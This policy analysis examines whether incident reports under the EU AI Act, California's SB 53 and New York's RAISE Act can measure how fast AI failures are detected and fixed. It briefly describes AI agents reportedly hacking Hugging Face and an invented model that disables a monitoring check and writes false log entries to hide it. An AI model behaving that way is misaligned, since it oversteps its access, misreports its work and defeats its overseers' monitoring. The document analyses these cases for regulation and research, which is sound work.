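# Mandatory AI incident reports as a source of data on how fast AI failures are detected and corrected

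## The three reporting laws and the times to be measured

Three laws require companies that build AI systems to notify a government body when one of those systems fails in a serious way: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Most of their deadlines fall between one and fifteen days, so that officials hear of a danger while they can still act on it. Each incident report is also a dated record of a failure, so a large enough collection might let the public measure how long AI failures go unnoticed and how long companies then take to correct them.

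Those lengths of time matter because a common argument for releasing AI systems depends on them. Developers often release a system in steps, first to a few users and then to many, or as a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last. They argue that this lets them find failures early, while the stakes are low, and correct them before the next step.

### The claim about step-by-step release

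OpenAI has made this argument in writing several times. *How we think about safety and alignment*, its statement of principles from early 2025, says that if world-changing AI arrived in one sudden leap, developers could only practice for it by treating today's systems with far more caution than their apparent power calls for. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems instead, and argues that in this case developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. It calls this practice iterative deployment and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

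OpenAI had already expressed this idea about two years after it began opening its models to outside developers in June 2020. It wrote that it had learned far more about safety and misuse from deployment than it could have from research alone, partly because the misuse it saw often differed from the misuse it had feared most. The most recent and most specific version is in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), where OpenAI credited iterative deployment with letting it "find and address gaps before expanding access." That post concerns a model in limited use inside the company. It describes the order of events (staff saw unwanted behaviour, paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and restored access) but gives no dates for when the behaviour began, when staff noticed it or when the repair was complete, so an outsider cannot tell how long the gaps stayed open.

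Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticised the 2025 statement soon after it appeared. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that it subtly tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Timing figures would not settle this dispute about the burden of proof, but they are relevant to it. If failures typically take months to come to light, a lack of evidence of danger on the day of release is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

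Step-by-step release can work as a safety method only if the company notices and fixes failures faster than it takes the steps. Suppose a fault takes a month to notice and another month to repair. If releases come a year apart, the company can fix the fault and learn from it well before the next release. But if they come every six weeks, the next system goes out while engineers are still working on the fault, and it may carry the same fault to more people. Speed is necessary but not sufficient, since some failures could do permanent damage in an hour. People could measure that speed if they had the dates.

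### One failure from start to finish

An invented case shows which dates would be needed to measure how fast a failure is detected and corrected. A company sells employers in one EU country a tool that ranks job applicants. On 1 March 2028 it ships an update that makes the tool mark down people who have taken parental leave. Nobody at the company knows until 12 April, when an engineer looking into a rejected applicant's complaint recognises the pattern. The next day the company switches the ranking off and employers go back to reading applications themselves. This stops the harm, but the faulty model is still on the company's servers. The company then spends some days establishing that the tool caused the rejections, and on 24 April it files a report with the national regulator. On 1 June it replaces the faulty model with a retrained one that doesn't have the fault. The public learns of the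 failure on 15 September, when the regulator publishes a summary.

| Moment | Meaning | Date in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The failure begins, whether or not anyone has noticed it | 1 March 2028 |
| Detection | The responsible company first recognises the failure | 12 April |
| Containment | The company stops the ongoing harm, perhaps leaving the cause in place | 13 April |
| Report | The company files a report with a government body | 24 April |
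| Correction | The company removes the cause | 1 June |
| Publication | The public can first learn of the failure | 15 September |

Three intervals on this timeline need separate names. Detection time, sometimes called detection latency, runs from onset to detection and is 42 days here. Reporting delay runs from detection to the filing of the report and is 12 days. Correction time runs from detection to the removal of the cause and is 50 days. The fault existed for 42 + 50 = 92 days. Reporting delay is not added because the company wrote its report while working on the repair.

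Detection is dated to when the company recognizes the failure, because the claim about step-by-step release concerns what developers learn. In the example, the rejected applicant suspected something before the engineer did, but that suspicion does not count as detection. Containment is listed separately because it is easy to confuse with correction. Applicants faced the faulty ranking for 43 days, until the company switched it off. Treating that date as the correction date would give a correction time of one day instead of 50.

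The order of events can vary. A company may report a failure before containing it, and a journalist may publish the story before the company files a report. Some companies may contain a failure but never correct it, so the only figure to record is the number of days it has gone uncorrected so far.

A legal deadline limits only the reporting delay. California's runs from discovering the incident, New York's from determining or reasonably believing that one has occurred, and the EU's from becoming aware of it. None runs from onset. If the engineer in the example had not looked into the complaint until 1 December, detection time would have been 275 days, and a report on 13 December would still have met a 15-day deadline. With the original dates, a 72-hour rule would have required the company to file by 15 April, but the fault would still have gone unnoticed for 42 days and the repair would still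 have ended on 1 June.

Deadlines may well have indirect effects. A regulator who hears early can press for a faster repair, and a company that expects to write reports may keep better logs, but the law guarantees neither. Article 73 of the EU AI Act comes closest to limiting correction time. It requires a company to investigate without delay after reporting and to take corrective action, but sets no number of days for finishing. The reporting sections of the two state laws set no time limit for repairs.

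### Whom the laws bind

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are called large frontier developers and have further duties. All frontier developers must report any critical safety incident, the law's term for four listed kinds of failure, to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence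 Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially.

New York's RAISE Act follows the California law closely. Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025 and signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and the Act applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York. The main difference is that a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so (New York State Senate, *Reporting*). Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity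 and Trust (DIGIT). DIGIT has already opened registration for large frontier developers, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November, but the duty to report begins only on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted frontier AI legislation, which starts in 2027 according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

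The EU AI Act covers many more companies. It applies to anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Two groups must report serious incidents, which the Act defines by the kind of harm. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, report to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator) of the country where the incident occurred, usually within 15 days of learning of it. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

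These European duties begin in stages. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service, the rules for general-purpose models apply from August 2025 and are enforced from August 2026. A 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. The company in the invented example would have been in the earlier group.

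### The argument for using the reports

The findings at the head of SB 53 explain that prompt reports let the government monitor, assess and respond to emerging threats. Lawmakers did not write the three reporting laws to measure how fast companies detect and correct failures, but the SB 53 findings also call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" that gives the public and the government timely and accurate information. This gives researchers reason to hope that the reports will be useful data. A company that writes about its failures voluntarily chooses which cases to describe and which dates to mention, whereas a legal duty covers the embarrassing cases too and requires every company to answer the same questions.

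The argument that these records could let the public measure detection and correction times has five premises:

1. Companies must report the failures that matter.
2. The reports state when each failure began, when the company detected it and when the company removed the cause.
3. Those dates are exact and consistent enough to calculate detection time and correction time.
4. Companies file enough reports to support conclusions about AI failures in general.
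5. The public can see the reports, or figures that officials have compiled from them.

The laws may not require companies to report the failures that matter. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026, and that SB 53 did not cover the breach. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a later announcement from the governor's office, recommends expanding incident reporting. Gaps like this would reduce the number of reports and could also bias the data. The laws define reportable failures largely by harm, and a failure that a company catches within hours will often have harmed nobody. If such cases go unreported, detection will look slower than it usually is.

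An honest report can still give the wrong date. Suppose the ranking tool became faulty on 1 March but first kept a qualified applicant from getting a job on 20 March. A form with a single space for "date of incident" might record 20 March, and anyone calculating from it would get a detection time of 23 days instead of 42. The company might not know when the fault began by the time it files, since working that out can take longer than the deadline allows. All three laws let companies add information later, but this helps only if they add the missing date.

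*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the European Commission has asked the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where the EU was affected and how they changed their safety practices in response. The Commission would presumably not need to ask for a count if it already had a full set of incident reports.

The premises are not equally important. If officials keep the reports secret, outsiders cannot measure anything, but officials still can, and they could publish averages without naming a company. If the reports omit the date of onset, nobody can calculate detection times, not even officials. A shortage of reports is less damaging than either problem. Five complete reports could not establish how long detection usually takes, but a single report showing that a developer had missed a serious failure for half a year, and had released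 two more models in the meantime, would be hard to reconcile with a confident claim that step-by-step release reveals failures early.

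## Which AI failures must be reported

Which AI failures companies must report depends on two definitions. The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents. California and New York require reports of critical safety incidents, which both states define in the same words. Illinois uses that definition too, as Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Both definitions depend mostly on harm that has already happened, but they cover different harms, so a failure that a company must report in the EU often needs no report in California or New York.

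### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four results. The 2026 amendments left the definition unchanged, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Many of its terms are vague, and DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) reports broad criticism from industry on that point. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) offers a reading of each result for high-risk systems:

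- (a) The death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health. The Commission includes illness or injury that puts someone in hospital, temporary loss of a bodily function, and psychological illness that keeps someone from functioning day to day.
- (b) A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A disruption is irreversible if, for example, someone has to rebuild physical equipment, or if essential records are lost and nobody can reconstruct them. A power cut that ends the same evening would presumably not qualify.
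- (c) An infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. The word "serious" does not appear here, but the Commission reads it in. It would require reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action.
- (d) Serious harm to property or the environment. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the thing for its purpose, and the damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price.

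The Commission defines a malfunction broadly, as any failure of a function to perform as intended or to meet the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. Its examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and temporary downtime, and it does not strictly separate malfunctions from incidents. Such faults are presumably common, so whether one must be reported depends almost entirely on whether it leads to one of the listed harms.

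"Directly or indirectly" is also broad. The Commission reads it to cover any harm that would not, or probably would not, have occurred without the malfunction, even if a human decision came in between. If software misreads a scan and a doctor therefore gives the wrong treatment, the software has indirectly harmed the patient. The Commission applies this reading only if the user used the system as intended, or misused it in a way that the provider could reasonably have foreseen.

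Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires only providers of high-risk systems to report failures. For those that make AI medical devices or already report under equivalent EU rules, the Act requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights. If an AI diagnostic device contributes to a death, the AI Act records will not include it unless the failure also infringed those rights, so researchers would have to look for it in the medical-device records.

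Article 55(1)(c) separately requires providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents, and to report them and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty applies whether or not anyone has put the model to a high-risk use. The Commission's draft guidance does not cover this duty, so the detail comes from the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act.

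The Code's list of reportable outcomes follows the Act's four kinds of harm and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The Code does not require a breach to injure anyone, but its glossary gives precedence to the Act's definitions where the two conflict. A company could therefore argue that a breach without any of the four harms is not a serious incident.

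The Code also defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Companies do not have to file an incident report for a near miss, but they may include data on near misses in a report about a related serious incident. A near miss can also be a reason to update the model report, the risk document that companies give to the AI Office.

### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

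California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* list four categories of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm.

| Category | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them | Yes: death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes: harm resulting from that risk |
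| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Yes: death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning in these laws. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or property losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

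- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Both laws exclude risks from information that is already publicly available in similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from other software combined with the model, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of company shares does not count as property damage.

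An earlier version of California's bill covered more incidents. *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes that the bill's backers had made to address opponents' concerns. One change limited certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm." Arnold and Llerena argue that this limit defeats much of the purpose of reporting, because the government and the public will already know about an incident that kills many people or does massive damage.

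### Four invented cases

The following cases show how differently the laws treat failures that a safety researcher would want to know about.

| Case | EU duty for high-risk systems | EU duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool marks down people who took parental leave | Yes, if the effect is on a large scale | Only if the tool runs on such a model | No |
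| A thief copies a frontier model's weights, with no injuries | No | Yes under the Code, doubtful under the Act's own definition | No |
| A user dies after a chatbot encourages self-harm | Usually not | Yes, if the company finds or reasonably suspects a link | Probably not |
| A model deceives its developer during internal work, with no injuries | No | No | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

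The maker of the biased hiring tool in the earlier timeline reported it to a national regulator. The tool marked down applicants for taking parental leave, which would mostly affect women, and the European Commission gives a recruitment system that excludes candidates by gender as an example of a reportable infringement. But if the tool had marked down only four applicants at one employer, its maker could reasonably have decided that the problem was too small to report.

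Whether the company must report also depends on when it first sold the tool. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a hiring system already on the market when the high-risk rules start in December 2027 comes under them only if someone substantially modifies it later. If the company had first sold its tool in 2026, it would have to report only if the March 2028 update was a substantial modification, which roughly means a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance, or a change to its intended purpose. In California and New York the company would have nothing to report, even if it were a frontier developer, because the tool injured nobody and created no catastrophic risk.

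In the second case, a thief breaks into a frontier developer's servers in January and copies a model's weights, and a security engineer finds evidence of the theft in March. The thief can now run the model without the developer's safeguards. The two state laws require no report, because the theft has not led to death or bodily injury. The $1 billion threshold does not apply either, because the model itself must do one of the three listed things, and here a person stole the weights. If the thief used the model to injure someone two years later, the theft could become reportable then, long after the developer detected it.

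EU law treats the theft of weights differently. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* covers the transfer of weights by an unauthorised outsider, so a company that follows it would report the theft. A company that relied on the AI Act's definition could argue that the theft caused none of the four harms. Harm to property comes closest, but the Commission's draft test for high-risk systems depends on whether the owner can still use the property, and a company can still use its weights after someone copies them.

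In the third case, a man dies by suicide after a general-purpose chatbot has encouraged him to harm himself over several weeks. A death is a serious incident under EU law even if the AI system caused it only indirectly. Article 73 probably does not apply, because a general-purpose chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, but Article 55 does if the underlying model has systemic risk. The Code then calls for a report once the model's provider establishes or reasonably suspects that the model led to the death. If a small firm runs the chatbot on another company's model, that company may be slow to find out about the death. The Code therefore calls for model providers to check police reports, news coverage and social media, and to tell other firms and users how to report incidents to them.

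In California and New York, a single death is far below the threshold of 50. Even 60 such deaths would probably not qualify, because the harm must arise from a single incident. The company might have to report a loss of control that caused a death, but neither law defines loss of control, and a chatbot answering its user in the ordinary way does not obviously fit.

In the last case, a developer uses an unreleased model to write internal software. The model disables a monitoring check and writes false log entries to hide this, and an engineer discovers it three weeks later. California and New York may require a report even though nobody was hurt, because the model deceived its developer and subverted the developer's monitoring during ordinary work. The developer still has to judge whether the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Companies might disagree about whether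 it was a clumsy shortcut or a sign that the model could evade control when more is at stake.

In their analysis of the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, Arnold and Llerena consider this condition the hardest to satisfy. They also object that a company often cannot tell whether such conditions hold until somebody has investigated, and that reports are supposed to supply this information. Large frontier developers also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. An episode that the developer decides not to report may still appear in these summaries, but neither law requires them to give dates for individual failures.

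The EU requires no incident report in this case, because none of the four harms has occurred. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Code lists deception among the behaviours that could lead humans to lose control of a model, but does not make it a reportable outcome.

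None of the four cases clearly requires a report under both EU and state law. If detection took longer in the European records than in the American ones, that might only be because the two sets contain different kinds of failure.

### How the definitions distort timing data

Even if every company obeyed these laws, the harm requirement would leave out most failures that companies catch early, so the reports would make detection look slower than it is.

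Invented figures show how large the effect could be. Suppose that companies notice 100 faults in a year, and that the share of faults that do reportable harm rises with the time they go unnoticed:

| Detection time | Faults | Share that do reportable harm | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 60 | 5% | 3 |
| 30 days | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| 200 days | 10 | 90% | 9 |

The average detection time is about 30 days for all 100 faults, but about 84 days for the 27 that companies report. Anyone who had only the reports would conclude that companies take almost three times as long to detect faults as they actually do.

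The same effect can make the reported average rise even when companies are catching faults sooner. Suppose better monitoring lets companies catch 20 of the 30-day faults after two days. The average for all 100 faults falls from 30 days to about 25. But most of those 20 faults no longer do harm, so they no longer appear in the reports. The companies file 18 reports, half of them for 200-day faults, and the reported average rises from 84 days to about 109.

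Failures that nobody notices distort the figures in the opposite direction. All three duties to report begin only once a company knows or reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. Some hidden failures will be discovered and reported later, which causes a separate problem called right truncation, but others will never be discovered. Those may have gone unnoticed for longer than any reported failure, so leaving them out makes detection look faster than it is.

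Hidden failures are probably most common where the harm is indirect. A patient whose doctor missed an illness may never learn that software had marked the scan as normal, and a rejected job applicant usually has no way to compare the decision with decisions about other applicants. Even when the harm is obvious, such as a death, the company may not connect it to its AI system.

The original example, with 100 faults and 27 reports averaging 84 days, can show how the two distortions combine. Suppose there were also some faults that nobody noticed, each of which ran for 400 days until the company retired the system for some other reason. Nobody could report these faults, so the 27 reports would be the same however many there were. With five of them, the average time that a fault ran unnoticed would be about 48 days, and the reports would make companies look too slow. With 20, the average would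 be about 92 days, and the reports would make companies look too fast.

The reports alone cannot show whether measured detection times are overestimates or underestimates, because that depends on how many failures companies caught before any reportable harm and how many they never noticed. The reports count neither group, and collecting more of them would not help because the same kinds of failure would still be missing. Near-miss data could cover part of the first group if companies supplied it consistently. Estimating the number of unnoticed failures would require looking for them, for example by auditing a random sample of AI systems.

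The harm requirement can also make reported detection times too short. Harm attracts attention because people complain, journalists investigate and families sue. In the hiring case, a rejected applicant's complaint led the engineer to the fault. A fault that harms nobody may go unnoticed for years, and the reports leave out cases like that. Whether this outweighs the effect of leaving out failures caught early probably varies by type of failure.

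The deception category in the state laws avoids some of these problems because it does not require harm. A developer may have to report that a model deceived it, whether it caught the deception on the first day or after a year. But unnoticed failures are a bigger problem in this category than in the others, because a model that subverts its developer's monitoring interferes with the means of detection. Models that are better at this are less likely to appear in the records.

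The reports could support some conclusions even without a correction for missing cases. If nine accurate reports describe different faults that each went unnoticed for 200 days, at least nine such faults existed, however many others went unreported.

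## Deadlines and recorded dates under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has two separate schemes for reporting serious incidents, and in December 2026 only one is clearly in operation. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have to report to the AI Office. Most providers of high-risk AI systems will not have to report until December 2027 at the earliest. The schemes also collect different dates. Companies that follow the Code of Practice for general-purpose models report when an incident began and ended, whereas the article on high-risk systems does not specify what a report must contain.

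### What is in force in December 2026

The EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, on 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before those rules were due to start. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules were postponed because technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were behind schedule. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

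Article 73, which contains the reporting duty for high-risk systems, probably binds almost nobody yet. Read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026, and an online edition of the EU AI Act still gives that date. The Omnibus neither amends Article 73 nor lists it among the postponed provisions, which are the first three sections of Chapter III; Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But the article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the provision that determines which systems are high-risk.

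A few reports could still arrive before December 2027 from tests of high-risk systems. Article 60 of the Act lets companies test these systems in real-world conditions before selling them, and requires them to report serious incidents during the tests under Article 73. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 60, which refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses. However, a company could object that its system is not legally high-risk until December 2027.

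Even after the rules start, the exemption for unmodified older systems will keep many failures out of the records. Under the Omnibus recitals, the exemption covers a type of system, not just the copies already sold. If a company sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same tool for years without being subject to the high-risk rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The early records will therefore consist mostly of failures in new or redesigned systems, which may take more or less time to detect than failures in old ones.

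The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model inside it, incident reports go to the AI Office instead of a national regulator, with some exceptions such as critical infrastructure. The same applies to high-risk systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The deadlines stay the same. Article 73 will no longer cover AI in machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. A full set of European reports would have to combine records from the AI Office, national regulators and reporting under the machinery rules.

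The Commission's guidance on Article 73 is late. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September 2025, and took comments until 7 November, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The Commission's interpretation of the law and the reporting template it published with the draft are therefore provisional.

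### When a provider of a high-risk system must report

Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In any event, the provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident.

Shorter limits apply in three situations:

- If a person has died, the provider must report as soon as it establishes or suspects a causal link, and no later than 10 days after becoming aware of the incident.
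- If there is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the limit is two days from awareness.
- The two-day limit also applies to a widespread infringement, which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms the interests of people in several member states.

The hiring company in the first example sold its tool in only one country, so it had 15 days to report. Its engineer recognised the pattern on 12 April, which made the deadline 27 April, and the company filed on 24 April. If it had sold the tool across the EU and the same bias had affected applicants in several countries, the deadline might have been 14 April.

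This assumes that the company became aware of the incident on 12 April. Article 73 does not define awareness, so the company could argue for a later date. An event is a serious incident only if the AI system led, directly or indirectly, to one of the listed harms. On 12 April the company knew that its tool was treating some applicants differently, but it did not establish until 24 April that this had caused rejections. If awareness requires knowing both facts, the 15 days ended on 9 May.

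The earlier date seems the better reading, because "in any event" suggests a limit that applies even when the investigation is long. The phrase would add little if the 15 days began only when the investigation ended. But for measuring detection time, the ambiguity matters more than which reading is correct, because two companies with identical failures could honestly report different dates of awareness. If one gave 12 April and the other 24 April, their detection times would be 42 and 54 days.

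Awareness can also come much later than detection. Suppose a company discovers in March that its medical triage software underrates the symptoms of older patients. It starts work on a repair, believing that nurses have caught every error. In July a hospital tells the company that a patient was seriously harmed in May. The company detected the failure in March but became aware of a serious incident only in July. A researcher who treated the date of awareness as the date of detection would overstate the detection time by four months and miss that the company had known about the fault and left it in place.

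A report can also make detection look faster than it was. A provider may hear about a death weeks before it suspects that its software contributed, then enter the day it heard about the death as its date of awareness.

The deadline can run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer," meaning the organisation that uses the system, becomes aware of the incident. Deployers such as employers and hospitals will often notice a failure first. The Act requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, which the draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours (Taylor Wessing, 2025). If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the deployer must report the incident itself.

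Suppose that an employer using the hiring tool had noticed the bias on 2 April but had not told the company until 12 April. If the employer's awareness counted, the deadline would have been 17 April and the report of 24 April would have been a week late. The recorded date of awareness may therefore be that of a different organisation from the one that has to repair the system. That date is still useful, because the ten days between the employer's discovery and the company's partly explain why the fault lasted so long. But whoever files the report has to state whose awareness the date refers to, or nobody can separate the company's detection time from the time the news took to reach it.

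### After the first report

A provider may file an incomplete first report to meet the deadline and a complete one later. This is sensible for an early warning system, because early notice of a dangerous product is more useful to a regulator than a full account months later. It also gives the provider time to work out when the fault began. But Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report and does not say what makes a report complete. If the first report lists the date of onset as unknown, the date could stay unknown unless the regulator asks again.

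After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the repair and does not require the provider to tell the regulator when it is finished. In the hiring example, the report of 24 April could have truthfully said that the company was retraining the model. Without a later report, nobody outside the company would learn that it replaced the faulty model on 1 June.

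The Act could delay repairs, because a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who retrains a faulty model and deletes the old version may destroy the only evidence of how it behaved. The rule does not obviously stop a company from switching a system off, but a cautious company might hold back a quick fix until it has notified the regulator. The delay need not be long, since the company can notify the regulator with an incomplete report. The rule also helps with measurement, because a preserved model can be tested afterwards to find out which version introduced the fault.

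How well a company can date the onset of a fault will often depend on its logs. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is long enough for a fault that lasts 42 days. In the variant where the engineer did not look into the complaint until 1 December, a company that kept only six months of logs would have found the bias in its oldest entries, from about the beginning of June, and could have concluded only that it began before then. Its release history might still have pointed to the update of 1 March. But a system can also become less accurate gradually as the people it assesses change, and then even complete logs may give a range of dates instead of a single day.

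The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, and better monitoring should produce more accurate dates for failures. The original law required the Commission to set a compulsory template for providers' monitoring plans. The European Parliament and Council dropped that requirement in the Omnibus, and the Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template. This gives providers more freedom to adapt the plan to their own organisation, but makes them less likely to record the start of a failure in the same way.

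After receiving a report, the regulator has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a company to withdraw a dangerous product. In the hiring example, that deadline would have been 1 May. The regulator must also notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not it has acted. The date of a withdrawal order could show when the authorities intervened, but not when the harm stopped if the company had already switched the system off, as the hiring company did on 13 April. The notices to the Commission are potentially more valuable because they bring together reports from 27 national systems.

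### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable, as the National Law Review notes. Article 55 of the Act requires reports "without undue delay," but sets no deadline in days and does not list the dates a report must contain. Those details are in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice.

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI has already disclosed the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 to the AI Office, and they consider that the Act required it to do so.

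The Code's deadlines closely follow those of Article 73: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment or an infringement of fundamental rights. The Code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. This is clearer than the wording of Article 73, because a company may hear about a death before it knows that its model played a part.

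The larger difference is in what happens after the first report, because the Code sets a schedule that continues until the incident is over:

| Report | When the company must file it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Basic facts, including the start and end dates |
| Intermediate | At least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved | Updates to the initial report, and further information as it becomes available |
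| Final | Within 60 days after the incident is resolved | Everything on the Code's list, including the root cause |

This schedule is the best feature of the European rules for research on timing. A company that does not know the date of onset after five days must address the question again four weeks later, and again four weeks after that. If a repair is listed as unfinished in one report and done in the next, the company must have finished it between the two, even if neither report gives the day.

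The Code allows a company to include several similar incidents in its reports on the first one. If the company gives only one set of dates, failures with different detection times would look like a single case. Companies must keep their documentation for at least five years, so the AI Office could ask for the missing dates long after the final report.

This schedule binds only companies that have signed the Code, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that has not signed must still report under Article 55, but it can dispute what "without undue delay" means and which information is relevant.

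### The dates that reports must contain

The Code lists nine kinds of information for companies to report, to the best of their knowledge:

1. The start and end dates of the incident, or the best approximations.
2. The harm, and who suffered it.
3. The chain of events that led to the incident.
4. The model involved.
5. The material that shows how the model was involved.
6. What the company has done or intends to do in response.
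7. What it recommends that the authorities do.
8. The root cause, including the model's outputs and any failure of its safeguards.
9. Related patterns found in monitoring, such as data on near misses.

The initial report covers the first seven. If a company does not yet have some of the information, it must state this in the report, so a reader can distinguish an unknown date from one the company forgot to enter.

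Only the first item specifically includes dates. A conscientious company would probably also date each step in the chain of events and in its response. But another company could write that it "identified the issue and deployed a mitigation" and still cover the same items. The list does not include the date when the company detected the failure, although that date, or one close to it, determines the deadline.

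The start date could also mean the date of the first malfunction or of the first harm, like the "date of incident" in the hiring example. The Act's definition of a serious incident favours the malfunction date, since it separates the malfunction from the harm that follows, but a company reporting a death might enter the day of the death.

The end date is harder to interpret than the start date. Suppose the thief in the earlier example copied the model's weights on 10 January 2028, an engineer found evidence of the theft on 6 March, and the developer closed the security hole on 20 March. The incident started on 10 January, so if the report also gives the date when the engineer found the evidence, detection time can be calculated as 56 days. But the incident could have ended on 10 January, when the thief finished copying, or on 20 March, when the developer removed the cause. It may not have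 ended at all, since the thief still has the weights. Correction time is the 14 days from 6 March to 20 March, but someone who treated the end date as the correction date could calculate minus 56 days from a report that gave 10 January.

The same problem affects the final report, which is due 60 days after the incident is "resolved." The Code does not specify whether an incident is resolved when the company stops the harm or when it removes the cause. A developer might withdraw a faulty chatbot in one day but take six months to retrain the model. Under the first reading, the developer could file its final report while it was still retraining the model. The regular reports would stop, and the AI Office might never learn the date of correction.

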